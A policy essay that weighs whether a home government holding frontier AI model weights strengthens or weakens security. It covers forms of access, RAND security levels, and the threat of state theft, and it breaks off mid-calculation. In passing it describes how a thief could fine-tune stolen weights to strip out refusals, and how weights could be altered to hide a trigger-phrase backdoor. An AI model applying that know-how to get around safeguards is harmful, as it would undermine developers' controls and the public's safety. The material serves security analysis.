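# Home-Government Access to Frontier AI Model Weights: Security Asset or Liability?

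## What does it mean for a government to have access to a model's weights?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies ("developers"), most of them in the United States, train these models. Each model is stored in computer files as a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model and change it, so developers guard the weights about as closely as anything they own.

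A developer's home government, the one whose law binds it most directly, has its own interest in the model's weights. Some people argue that only a state can protect the weights from other states, and that a state that relies on a model must be sure it will remain available. Others answer that every additional holder gives thieves another target, and that a government with its own copy can use the model for anything without the developer's consent. Both sides use "access" for very different arrangements, from an official typing questions into a chatbot to government ownership of the company.

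### What is in the file, and what it is worth

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training the developer's computers run the model on a vast amount of text, compare its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After months of training, the weights have settled at values that produce good predictions, and the model can run without the training text or the computers used for training.

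So the costs are very lopsided. The newsletter Exponential View, in *The classified frontier* (2026), described training runs that cost billions of dollars and occupy hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) for months. Copying the result costs almost nothing. Take a model with a trillion weights, a round number chosen for illustration, at two bytes per weight:

10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

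A model's weights fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies them gets the model without spending the billions of dollars it took to develop, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice for some time.

To run the model, the thief also needs enough chips to hold the weights in fast memory. At roughly 100 gigabytes per chip, one running instance of the trillion-weight model takes about twenty chips, plus some room for working data, and serving thousands of people takes many more. The thief also needs software that matches the model's layout and splits the work across the chips, and engineers who can write that software if it did not come with the file. These requirements would not delay a capable state for long, but a small criminal gang might do better to sell the drive than to try to run the model.

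With the same equipment, a holder of the weights can train the model further on examples of its own choosing. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training run and can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Other safeguards include the filters and monitoring around the model and the contractual rules on its use. The filters and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights.

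The weights also don't include the recipe for the next model, so a copy becomes outdated. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from mid-2026, estimated that the models in use inside the top companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. Exponential View reported that a model that would have been at the frontier six months earlier could already be downloaded to a laptop, which overstates what a laptop can run but gets the trend right. A government that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs a steady supply of new weights.

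### Five forms of access

The table lists the forms of access from least to most extensive. Its entries describe what each party could technically do with the machines available to it. A contract may forbid some of these actions, and a law may override the contract.

| Form of access | Who can copy the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can monitor its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
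| Queries through an interface | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Testing before release | Developer, and the testers if they receive a copy | Developer, and the testers if they receive a copy | Developer, except on classified machines | Developer, except for a copy it has handed over |
| Copy run by a cloud firm in a classified enclave | Cloud firm | Cloud firm, normally with versions from the developer | Government and cloud firm | Government and cloud firm |
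| Copy the government runs itself | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Ownership or control of the developer | Government, through the company | Government, through the company | Government, through the company | Government, through the company |

An official who queries a model through an interface sends text in and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers or those of its cloud provider. When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2025, staff across the US national laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, presumably in this way. The developer sees the questions, can refuse some of them and can close the account. A user can still capture a little of the model's value by collecting many of its answers and training a weaker model on them, a practice known as distillation.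 According to Exponential View, Anthropic caught three Chinese companies generating more than 16 million conversations with its model Claude for that purpose.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

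The announcement also says that developers frequently give the center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, since testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous question. The agreements support testing in classified environments as well. If such an environment has no outside connection, someone has to carry in a copy of the weights. NIST does not describe how that works or what happens to the copy afterwards. "Testing" can therefore mean anything from a few weeks of queries to temporary custody, meaning possession of a copy with the power to decide who uses or changes it.

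Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, leaves the same question open. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. All of it is voluntary, and a separate clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing.

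The word "weights" appears nowhere in the order. Either an account on the developer's interface or a drive holding the weights in a safe at the NSA would satisfy its wording. The details belong in a framework that agencies had 60 days to design and that the administration has kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, asked the president to publish it. Five weeks later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the framework was still unpublished and listed open questions, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments.

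Critics have opposite concerns about the review. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that it is voluntary in practice, because the government can respond to a refusal with export controls. The America First Policy Institute thinks it covers too little, because the 30-day window applies to models that a company plans to release, and a company can use its best model internally for months without planning to release it. The institute proposes, among other remedies, requiring access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's best existing model. Officials would then get access much earlier, when few people even inside the company have worked with the model.

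**A copy in a classified enclave.** A classified enclave is a government computer environment for secret work, often disconnected from outside networks. A cloud firm installs the model on servers inside the enclave and runs it for the agency. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025) announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) named seven of them, including the cloud operators Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. It also reported that Claude had until then been the only AI tool permitted in classified settings. That can only be true of the Pentagon's own systems, because an OpenAI model had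 been running on a classified machine elsewhere in the government since the previous summer.

Neither account specifies who administers which servers, so the table's third row describes the general type rather than any one contract. Still, it is fairly clear that the developer cannot read prompts, filter them or cut off a user when the servers have no outside connection. Its remaining means of control are the behaviour it trained into the weights, its contract, and the option of withholding the next version. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting in court since early 2026, partly over how much control a contract gives a developer in that position.

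The best-documented case of a government running its own copy of a model is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory announced a plan to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, move the machine to a classified network, and share it with the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the models together, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. The planned work included research on how plutonium ages.

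Neither of the laboratory's announcements describes how the weights got there. According to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. They had to be carried in because the network has no outside connection through which to download them.

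Once the weights are on Venado, the people who run the machine control them. They could in principle copy the weights, retrain them, or keep using them after OpenAI had asked for them back. These operators work for Triad National Security, a contractor that manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy. The announcements don't include the contract terms or mention whether encryption ties the weights to that machine, which would make secret copying much harder.

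**Ownership or control.** The US government does not own a frontier developer, so there is no American example of this form. Ownership would differ from having a copy mainly in scope, since the owner gets the original weights, every later version, the training code and a say over the staff. Control can also be partial. In June 2026, an export directive from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models worldwide, and the department didn't need a copy of the weights to do this. This qualifies the last column of the table, because a home government can sometimes use the law to get a model shut off, whoever has the weights.

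### The White House Accord

The most publicised agreement of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, fits none of the five rows. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

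The government is not on that list of recipients. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and gives the government no copy of the weights, no interface account and no right to test. Trump called the Accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Officials did get a set of public promises and a forum in which to press the companies to keep them. At a December meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, the six companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline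 for the auditors to finish. If the Accord affects access to the weights at all, it is because each company's auditor, who works for the company rather than the government, may need some access to them.

### Three aims that pull apart

Security engineers try to protect a system's confidentiality, integrity, and availability, meaning that no one steals it, no one tampers with it, and its users can rely on having it. If someone steals a model's weights, the loss of confidentiality is permanent, because nobody can recall a copied file. Tampering may go unnoticed, because someone can alter the weights so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase. An outage or a cancelled contract can make the model unavailable.

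An arrangement can serve one of these aims and damage another. Venado, for example, is excellent for availability, since neither a cut cable nor a dispute with OpenAI would stop the model from running. Its effect on confidentiality is mixed, because the isolated network shuts out ordinary remote attackers, but a second site now holds the weights and a second group of people can reach them, which enlarges the attack surface. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cautions that isolated nuclear weapons systems are still not immune to cyberattack, and that the unclassified research systems around them are less tightly closed.

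The laboratory can check the integrity of its copy of o3 by freezing one version, computing a digital fingerprint of the files and confirming every day that nothing has changed. OpenAI cannot check this from outside. It also cannot send a repair over the network if it finds a flaw in the model, so someone has to carry the new files to the laboratory by hand.

In pre-release testing, government testers with classified knowledge may find a weakness that the developer would have missed, and the developer can fix it before millions of people depend on the model. But a version without safeguards then exists for the testers to use, and a thief would much rather have that version. Querying the model through an interface keeps the weights in the fewest hands, but the government can lose the service overnight. It also has to send its questions to a private company, and for an intelligence agency those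 questions may be more sensitive than the weights.

Whether access is an asset or a liability also depends on whose security is at stake. Suppose the NSA obtained a permanent copy of a new model with its safeguards off. The government would gain a tool that no supplier could withdraw. The developer would lose its say over how that copy is used and would have to rely on the agency to protect its most valuable property. The weights would not give the agency a log of users' chats, though they can contain fragments of the training text. Users might still reasonably worry that the agency could study the weights for weaknesses in a product they rely on. People in other countries, such as Canada and China, would disagree about whether the agency's new capability made them safer or threatened them.

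Writers on the subject often assume whose interests count without saying so. The America First Policy Institute is explicit, citing a "sacred responsibility to put the security of the American people first". HSF Kramer, which advises businesses that operate across borders, worries about customers who could suddenly lose a service they have built on. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from considering different people's interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar split within Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route of attack.

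### How well developers protect the weights now

All of these trade-offs depend on how secure the weights are where they are already stored. The usual scale for measuring this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which rank a system by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

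| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A capable professional making a moderate effort | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
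| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

Developers do not publish their scores on this scale, and what they do publish dates quickly. Anthropic gave one of the clearer public indications in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard for its newest model. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3 or slightly below, since RAND includes insiders at that level. Other leading developers are probably at a similar level, and some may have improved since. Wentz noted that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems by intruders looking for details of model design, and that FBI officials warn that China and other states are targeting American AI firms.

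The attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between SL3 and SL5, and few private companies have ever had to plan for an opponent that well funded. Governments have, and the case for their help begins with that experience. But a classified network does not meet SL5 just because it is classified. HSF Kramer cites a June 2026 news report that Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems.

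## Why do some argue that only a state can protect the weights?

Leading developers probably protect their weights at about SL3 on RAND's scale, far below SL5, the level meant to stop the top operations of the most capable states. Some people argue that only a state can close this gap. They reason that the weights are worth a foreign state's full espionage effort, that no company can withstand such an effort alone, and that states have means of protection that companies lack. They conclude that the state must guard the weights or hold them itself. Decent evidence supports the claims about espionage and the companies' weakness. The conclusion is shakier, because a state can guard the weights without holding them.

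### What the weights are worth to a spy service

Stealing the weights spares a state the cost of training a model, which is why RAND (2024) concentrated on protecting them. How hard a spy service will try to get them depends on what the model can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, granted in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, that a stolen GPT-4 would not do much for China. He was worried about a later model that could do AI research on its own. If China were two years behind and stole that model, it could set thousands of copies to work on a successor. Its progress would then be limited more by its chips than by its researchers, and the American lead would be gone.

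The victim of a theft could even end up behind the thief, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the firm Gladstone AI. The thief has its own discoveries as well as the stolen ones, and still has the money it would have spent on training. Harris and Harris add that whoever has more chips can run more copies of the same model, so an owner with a large surplus of computing power would keep some advantage.

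This was speculative in 2024 and is less so now. Anthropic considered Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, too powerful to release to the public immediately. A spy service would want a model like that to break into networks, even if the model couldn't do AI research.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a full effort by a large spy organisation, which attacks from several directions at once. Hackers probe the network while recruiters approach employees at every level of the company. Other teams tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre, or carry out side-channel attacks, which measure the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the computation inside. If these methods fail, the organisation can send people into the building.

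### Aschenbrenner's lockdown

In 2024 it was easy to argue that the companies were not ready to defend against state hackers. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any developer, rated itself level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. It would have needed level 3 to keep out a state like North Korea. A Google engineer had taken AI code by pasting it into the notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Russian hackers had just stolen emails from executives at Microsoft, which has a far bigger security budget than any start-up.

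Aschenbrenner proposed something close to a military programme. Data centres would have no outside connection and be guarded like the most secure military bases, whether they trained the model or served it. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling secrets, hold security clearances, and accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from several people. The NSA or a similar agency would keep testing the defences by trying to break in. The hardware would need encryption and a supply chain inspected from end to end.

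He argued that only a government has the authority and the experience to do all this. He cited a security expert who thought that China, if it made the theft its top priority, would probably still get the weights even after a private company ran a crash programme to protect them. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". That figure has been widely repeated, but it is one unnamed person's judgement, with no calculation to support it. It also has no time period, which matters because a 9 percent chance per year is very different from a 9 percent chance in total.

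Aschenbrenner also admitted that the government's security record was imperfect. His list of impressive feats of espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He claimed only that the government was the best guardian available.

Two and a half years later, his description of the companies is partly out of date, although the gap at SL4 and SL5 remains. Anthropic adopted its stricter standard in 2025, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the report on weights, says most frontier developers may already be taking the measures that the lower security levels call for.

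He also predicted that key research breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, which meant by the middle of 2026. Outsiders can't really tell whether that happened. Chinese models are close behind American ones, but that doesn't prove theft, because Chinese companies make their own discoveries. For example, DeepSeek published three techniques that, by Harris and Harris's estimate, together made its training more than ten times as efficient.

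The crackdown he thought inevitable has not come. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. The government has so far offered the developers help. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

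### What Gladstone found

The Gladstone study is the most detailed attempt to check how weak the companies' security is. Over 12 months, Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, people who had run state hacking campaigns, and researchers and executives at the leading developers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence people to see how such a team would attack it.

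The visitors thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months. Simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack, but nobody had installed them.

A former OpenAI researcher said the company left two software flaws unfixed for months after staff reported them. One gave people access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers without anyone noticing.

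Harris and Harris concluded that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers. Their published evidence supports less confidence than that, because nearly all of their witnesses are anonymous and they blacked out many of the details needed to check their claims. Insiders had told them in earlier research that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. But the public cases they cite involve phishing, trade secrets and a stolen Microsoft key, and none is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. Still, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, since a spy service that had stolen weights would keep quiet about it.

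The interviews are more convincing on how far the companies had to go. One former operator said that existing clusters of AI chips were "not even close to being close" to SL5. Reaching that level would almost certainly require new buildings. A security expert who works with the developers thought that even SL4 would take a massive investment and at least a year and a half to two years. On that estimate, a company that started when the study came out in April 2025 would be reaching SL4 about now.

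### What a state can do that a company can't

A company can guard its doors and search bags, but it can't tap a foreign embassy's phones, and breaking into a foreign spy service's computers to find out what the service had taken would be a crime. Harris and Harris argue that defenses alone won't protect a national AI project and that the people securing it must also act against foreign spies. The experienced operators they interviewed agreed that nobody knows whether such a capability works until someone has used it on a real adversary.

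Intelligence agencies also know about attack methods they have never made public. A developer designing a data centre has to guess how much a rival could learn from the building's electromagnetic emissions, while the NSA has a much better idea. At the time of the study, developers weren't even getting regular threat briefings.

The government's secrecy rules also go further than the laws that protect company secrets. An employee who sells a company's secrets can already go to prison, and prosecutors charged the Google engineer over code that belonged to Google. But the secrecy rules also let the government investigate people before they start work, restrict whom they talk to, and punish careless handling as well as theft. These rules normally cover information that the government owns, commissions or controls, which gives some people a reason to want the weights under government control.

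The state's other supposed advantages seem weaker. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, monitoring staff for odd behaviour and commissioning independent audits, according to AI Frontiers. A company can adopt all of these sensible measures. Government vetting is slow and can miss a criminal record in another county. Although Harris and Harris want more state involvement, they prefer private background checks for their proposed project because good ones are faster and more thorough.

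Vetting also shrinks the pool of talent. By one count, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and investigators might never clear many of them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on weights, thinks this objection rests on a misreading. Most people at a developer never need to read the full weights directly, so even SL5 would put only small groups under the strictest rules.

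### Why a careful company loses ground

Much of the evidence against the companies, such as the unfixed flaws at OpenAI, shows that they didn't try, not that they couldn't succeed. Aschenbrenner himself pointed out that trading firms, without any help from the NSA, keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation. So why would a developer with billions of dollars leave its most valuable file poorly guarded?

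Part of the answer is competition. Take two developers that are exactly level, and suppose that strict security slows research by 10 percent, the figure Aschenbrenner used for illustration. In a year, the careful company makes

12 months × 0.9 = 10.8 months

of progress, and it finishes the year about five weeks behind its careless rival. Customers and investors notice that. A foreign spy service, meanwhile, robs the careless company and gets the full 12 months' worth. The careful company has paid for security and the country has gained almost nothing from it.

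If both companies accept the slowdown, neither falls behind the other, and if the security works, the thief gets nothing. Both companies might prefer this outcome, and the public should, but neither company can achieve it alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and the usual solution is a rule that binds everyone.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he thought the company's leaders expected at most a light punishment for bad security, but expected to lose their chance of building the technology first if they fell behind. He said this was only a guess and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

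As RAND notes, developers have always had a commercial reason to protect their models, and it is probably strong enough to get them to fairly high security levels. But it reflects only the company's own losses. If a stolen model helps a hostile state attack hospitals or power stations, most of the damage falls on people with no financial interest in the developer. The shortfall in protection should therefore be largest at SL4 and SL5, where security is most expensive and the public has the most at stake.

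The state can impose a binding rule without taking anything. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers first report their protections to the government and later have to meet fixed standards, under threat of being barred from buying large numbers of advanced chips if they refuse. At the highest levels of security, Belfield expects developers to need advice and support from their country's security agencies. Governments could also make security less of a burden. Harris and Harris want the state to help pay for tools that let researchers work quickly inside a secure environment, which would shrink the 10 percent.

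### Help is not custody

The best-known official proposal for a state project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Its 2024 report called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Harris and Harris cite this among the growing calls for the government to help secure AI research. But the recommendation, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, is about racing to build AGI. Someone could support that program while believing that companies already protect their weights well, or worry about theft without supporting the program.

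People also often cite RAND's 2024 report in support of state control. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from the frontier companies and six from national security agencies. It was written for developers and does not cover what governments should do. Hastings-Woodhouse summarises it as finding that developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states without government assistance. That assistance could be as limited as a weekly briefing, so the finding alone does not show that a government should hold a copy of the weights.

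Section 4(c) of the White House's June 2026 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Departments of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure their most advanced AI. The table compares the kinds of help the section lists with other things people want from the state.

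| What developers lack | What the state can do | Listed in section 4(c)? | Does the state need a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how foreign services attack | Share intelligence and stage practice attacks | Yes | No |
| Thorough vetting of staff | Help with background checks | Yes | No |
| Research too big for one company | Share the work | Yes | No |
| Data centres that can resist a state | Help strengthen the buildings and networks | Yes | No, unless the state runs the site |
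| Power to disrupt foreign spies | Conduct counterintelligence operations | No | No |
| A rule that binds every rival | Pass a law or regulation | No | No |

The memorandum also offers technical support like that given to defence contractors. The comparison is apt because Aschenbrenner's own example involves secrets that the state guards but companies hold. He wanted AI secrets to get the same treatment as the blueprints for the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine. Two private companies, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics, build these and keep the blueprints on their own premises under strict government rules.

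Section 4(c) is voluntary, so a developer that would rather move fast can decline, which brings back the collective-action problem. A security requirement for all frontier developers would fill this gap in the American approach more directly than a government copy of the weights would.

Recent work on SL5 also assumes that companies will do much of the building and keep the weights, while the state contributes knowledge. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), whose first version appeared in May, was developed over several months with frontier developers, government partners and security experts. It deals first with the steps that take years, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and training an organisation to run them. It uses NIST's standard catalogue of security controls, and later versions are due to match its requirements to those the Pentagon applies to secret data in the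 cloud.

Some of the strongest measures are plain engineering. RAND's design for SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Take the two-terabyte model from earlier and a connection that lets out 100 kilobytes a second. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), this is enough for 25,000 tokens a second, plenty for a team of researchers using the model internally. Copying the whole file through the same connection would take

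2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 231 days

and somebody ought to notice before then. A public service with millions of users needs far more output, so the limit protects it less. It also does nothing against a thief who carries out the drives. But a company can install it without asking anyone.

A government that held the weights would still face some of the hardest problems. About 70 percent of the small chips that manage servers, which run even when the server is off, come from one company in Taiwan, and Harris and Harris worry that China could tamper with them. A government data centre would have to buy from the same strained supply chain until someone built an alternative.

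Research insights are even harder to protect than weights. RAND's follow-up report lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that some insights can be conveyed in a brief conversation. The people who have these insights work for the developers. If they could still talk freely, moving the weights to a secure government facility would protect the finished model but leave the next one exposed.

The argument does support state custody if one heavily guarded site replaces the separate data centres of half a dozen companies. A spy service would then have fewer places to attack, and the state could concentrate its effort on one site. Belfield proposes a joint project of this kind in the longer term between the United States, its allies and the companies, and thinks it could be more secure than leaving the work to large technology firms. The gain depends on the companies giving up their own copies, because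 otherwise the government's copy would be an additional one to guard.

Even the people most alarmed about theft hesitate to put officials in charge. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted doubted that the government could run a frontier project day to day, including some who worked inside it. Harris and Harris recommended a partnership in which a government department supervises security and the companies do the technical work.

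### Owning the companies for other reasons

Proposals for public ownership of AI companies multiplied in 2026, but they aren't arguments about theft. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration have reportedly discussed taking shares. Adam Thierer opposes these proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft", and thinks both rest on the mistaken idea that AI is too important for competitive markets.

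Thierer's main objection is that companies in a market learn which ideas work through trial and error, whereas under government ownership officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He expects this to reduce innovation, weaken the country and threaten free speech. He would rather rely on taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

Thierer's objection concerns the drawbacks of state control, but it also bears on the argument about theft. Aschenbrenner said it was better for America to keep 90 percent of its research speed than to have China steal everything. If Thierer is right, full state control would slow American research by much more than 10 percent, and the trade-off looks worse. But his objection has little force against background checks or shared warnings about hackers, and a security standard for every frontier developer is at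 least close to the general regulation he prefers.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership for reasons that have almost nothing to do with espionage. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the few very rich men who control it are untrustworthy. In an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argued that if the industry is as vital to national security as it claims, it is too important to leave to billionaires, and the government should use its emergency economic powers to take control when the companies ask for a bailout. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, similarly complain that market incentives turned companies founded to serve humanity into guardians of investor value.

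If companies could secure their model weights perfectly, Aschenbrenner's case for a government project would lose most of its force, but Ackerman's would be just as strong, since the same people would still own the companies. Ackerman's aims also call for a different kind of access, because giving the NSA a copy of the weights would not reduce billionaires' control of the industry or give the public more say over AI.

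## When does a government copy make theft more likely?

Whether a government copy makes theft more likely depends mostly on what happens to the existing copies. If the government adds a copy while the developer keeps its own, thieves have another place to try. If it takes over the developer's only copy, or merges several companies' projects into one guarded project, thieves may have fewer places to try, as long as the previous holders actually delete their files.

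As far as outsiders can tell, the US government's copies have all been in addition to the developers' own. OpenAI kept o3 after delivering a copy to Los Alamos, and the companies that supply the Pentagon's classified networks still run their models for paying customers.

### The arithmetic of a second copy

Suppose that several holders each have a copy of the same weights, and that a thief's success against one of them has no bearing on the others. Call the first holder's chance of losing its copy within a year p₁, the second's p₂, and so on. The first holder gets through the year with probability 1 − p₁. To get the chance that they all do, multiply these probabilities together. The chance that at least one holder loses its copy is whatever is left over:

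1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...

One loss is enough, because a thief only needs one copy.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the numbers from here on are purely illustrative. Say the developer has a 10 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year. The government is a much better guard, and its copy has a 4 percent chance. Together that makes

1 − (0.90 × 0.96) = 1 − 0.864 = 13.6%

So the weights are less safe than before, even though the new holder is more careful. An added copy can't by itself lower the total risk of theft, however well the government guards it, and at best it adds almost nothing to that risk. The NSA may well guard secrets better than a start-up, but this doesn't settle whether it should have a copy.

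Help that comes with the copy can lower the total. Suppose that in exchange for the weights an agency vets the developer's staff and warns it about planned attacks, and that this cuts the developer's risk from 10 percent to 5. The total is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.96), or 8.8 percent, which is better than the original 10. The exchange pays off as long as the government's own risk, g, is low enough:

1 − 0.95 × (1 − g) < 0.10, so g < 1 − 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

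Above about 5.3 percent, the danger to the new copy cancels out the help.

Trading a copy for the government's help only makes sense, though, if the help isn't available without the copy. The case for state protection rests on things like threat warnings and background checks, which the government can provide without holding any weights. With the help alone, the risk of theft is 5 percent, so the copy adds 3.8 percentage points.

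| Arrangement (illustrative numbers) | Developer's yearly risk | Government's yearly risk | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 10% | – | 10% |
| Government adds a copy | 10% | 4% | 13.6% |
| Government adds a copy and helps the developer | 5% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Government helps without a copy | 5% | – | 5% |
| Government takes over the only copy | – | 4% | 4% |

The option in the last row is rarely available, even though it looks best. A company needs the weights to run a model and sell access to it, so it can't give them up unless the government takes over the whole service. A takeover is more plausible for a model that the company hasn't released. Even then, someone has to find and delete all the backups and the intermediate versions saved during training, because if any survive, the government has added a copy.

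### What the formula leaves out

The two holders wouldn't really be independent, because they would probably buy the same chips, run much of the same software and rely on the same few cloud firms. Shared weaknesses of this kind make the total chance of theft slightly lower, because both copies are more likely to be stolen in the same year, and the second theft takes nothing new. If the government lost its copy only in years when thieves also robbed the developer, the chance of losing the weights would be 10 percent. If the two thefts never fell in the same year, it would be 14 percent. With these numbers, assuming independence changes the answer by a few points at most.

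A government copy is more worrying if the connection between the holders makes each of them easier to steal from. The developer has to deliver new versions, and some engineers will need accounts on both sides. If these links raise the developer's risk from 10 percent to 12 percent, the total risk of theft rises from 13.6 percent to 15.5 percent. In the CSIS analysis of the national laboratories' AI partnerships, Wentz expects attackers to target less protected partners when the laboratories' systems are well defended. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group affiliated with China, has already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to get sensitive data from valuable targets.

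Developers also keep far more than one copy already. The trillion-weight model from earlier needs about twenty chips for each running instance, so a company serving it on 100,000 chips has

100,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000 running copies

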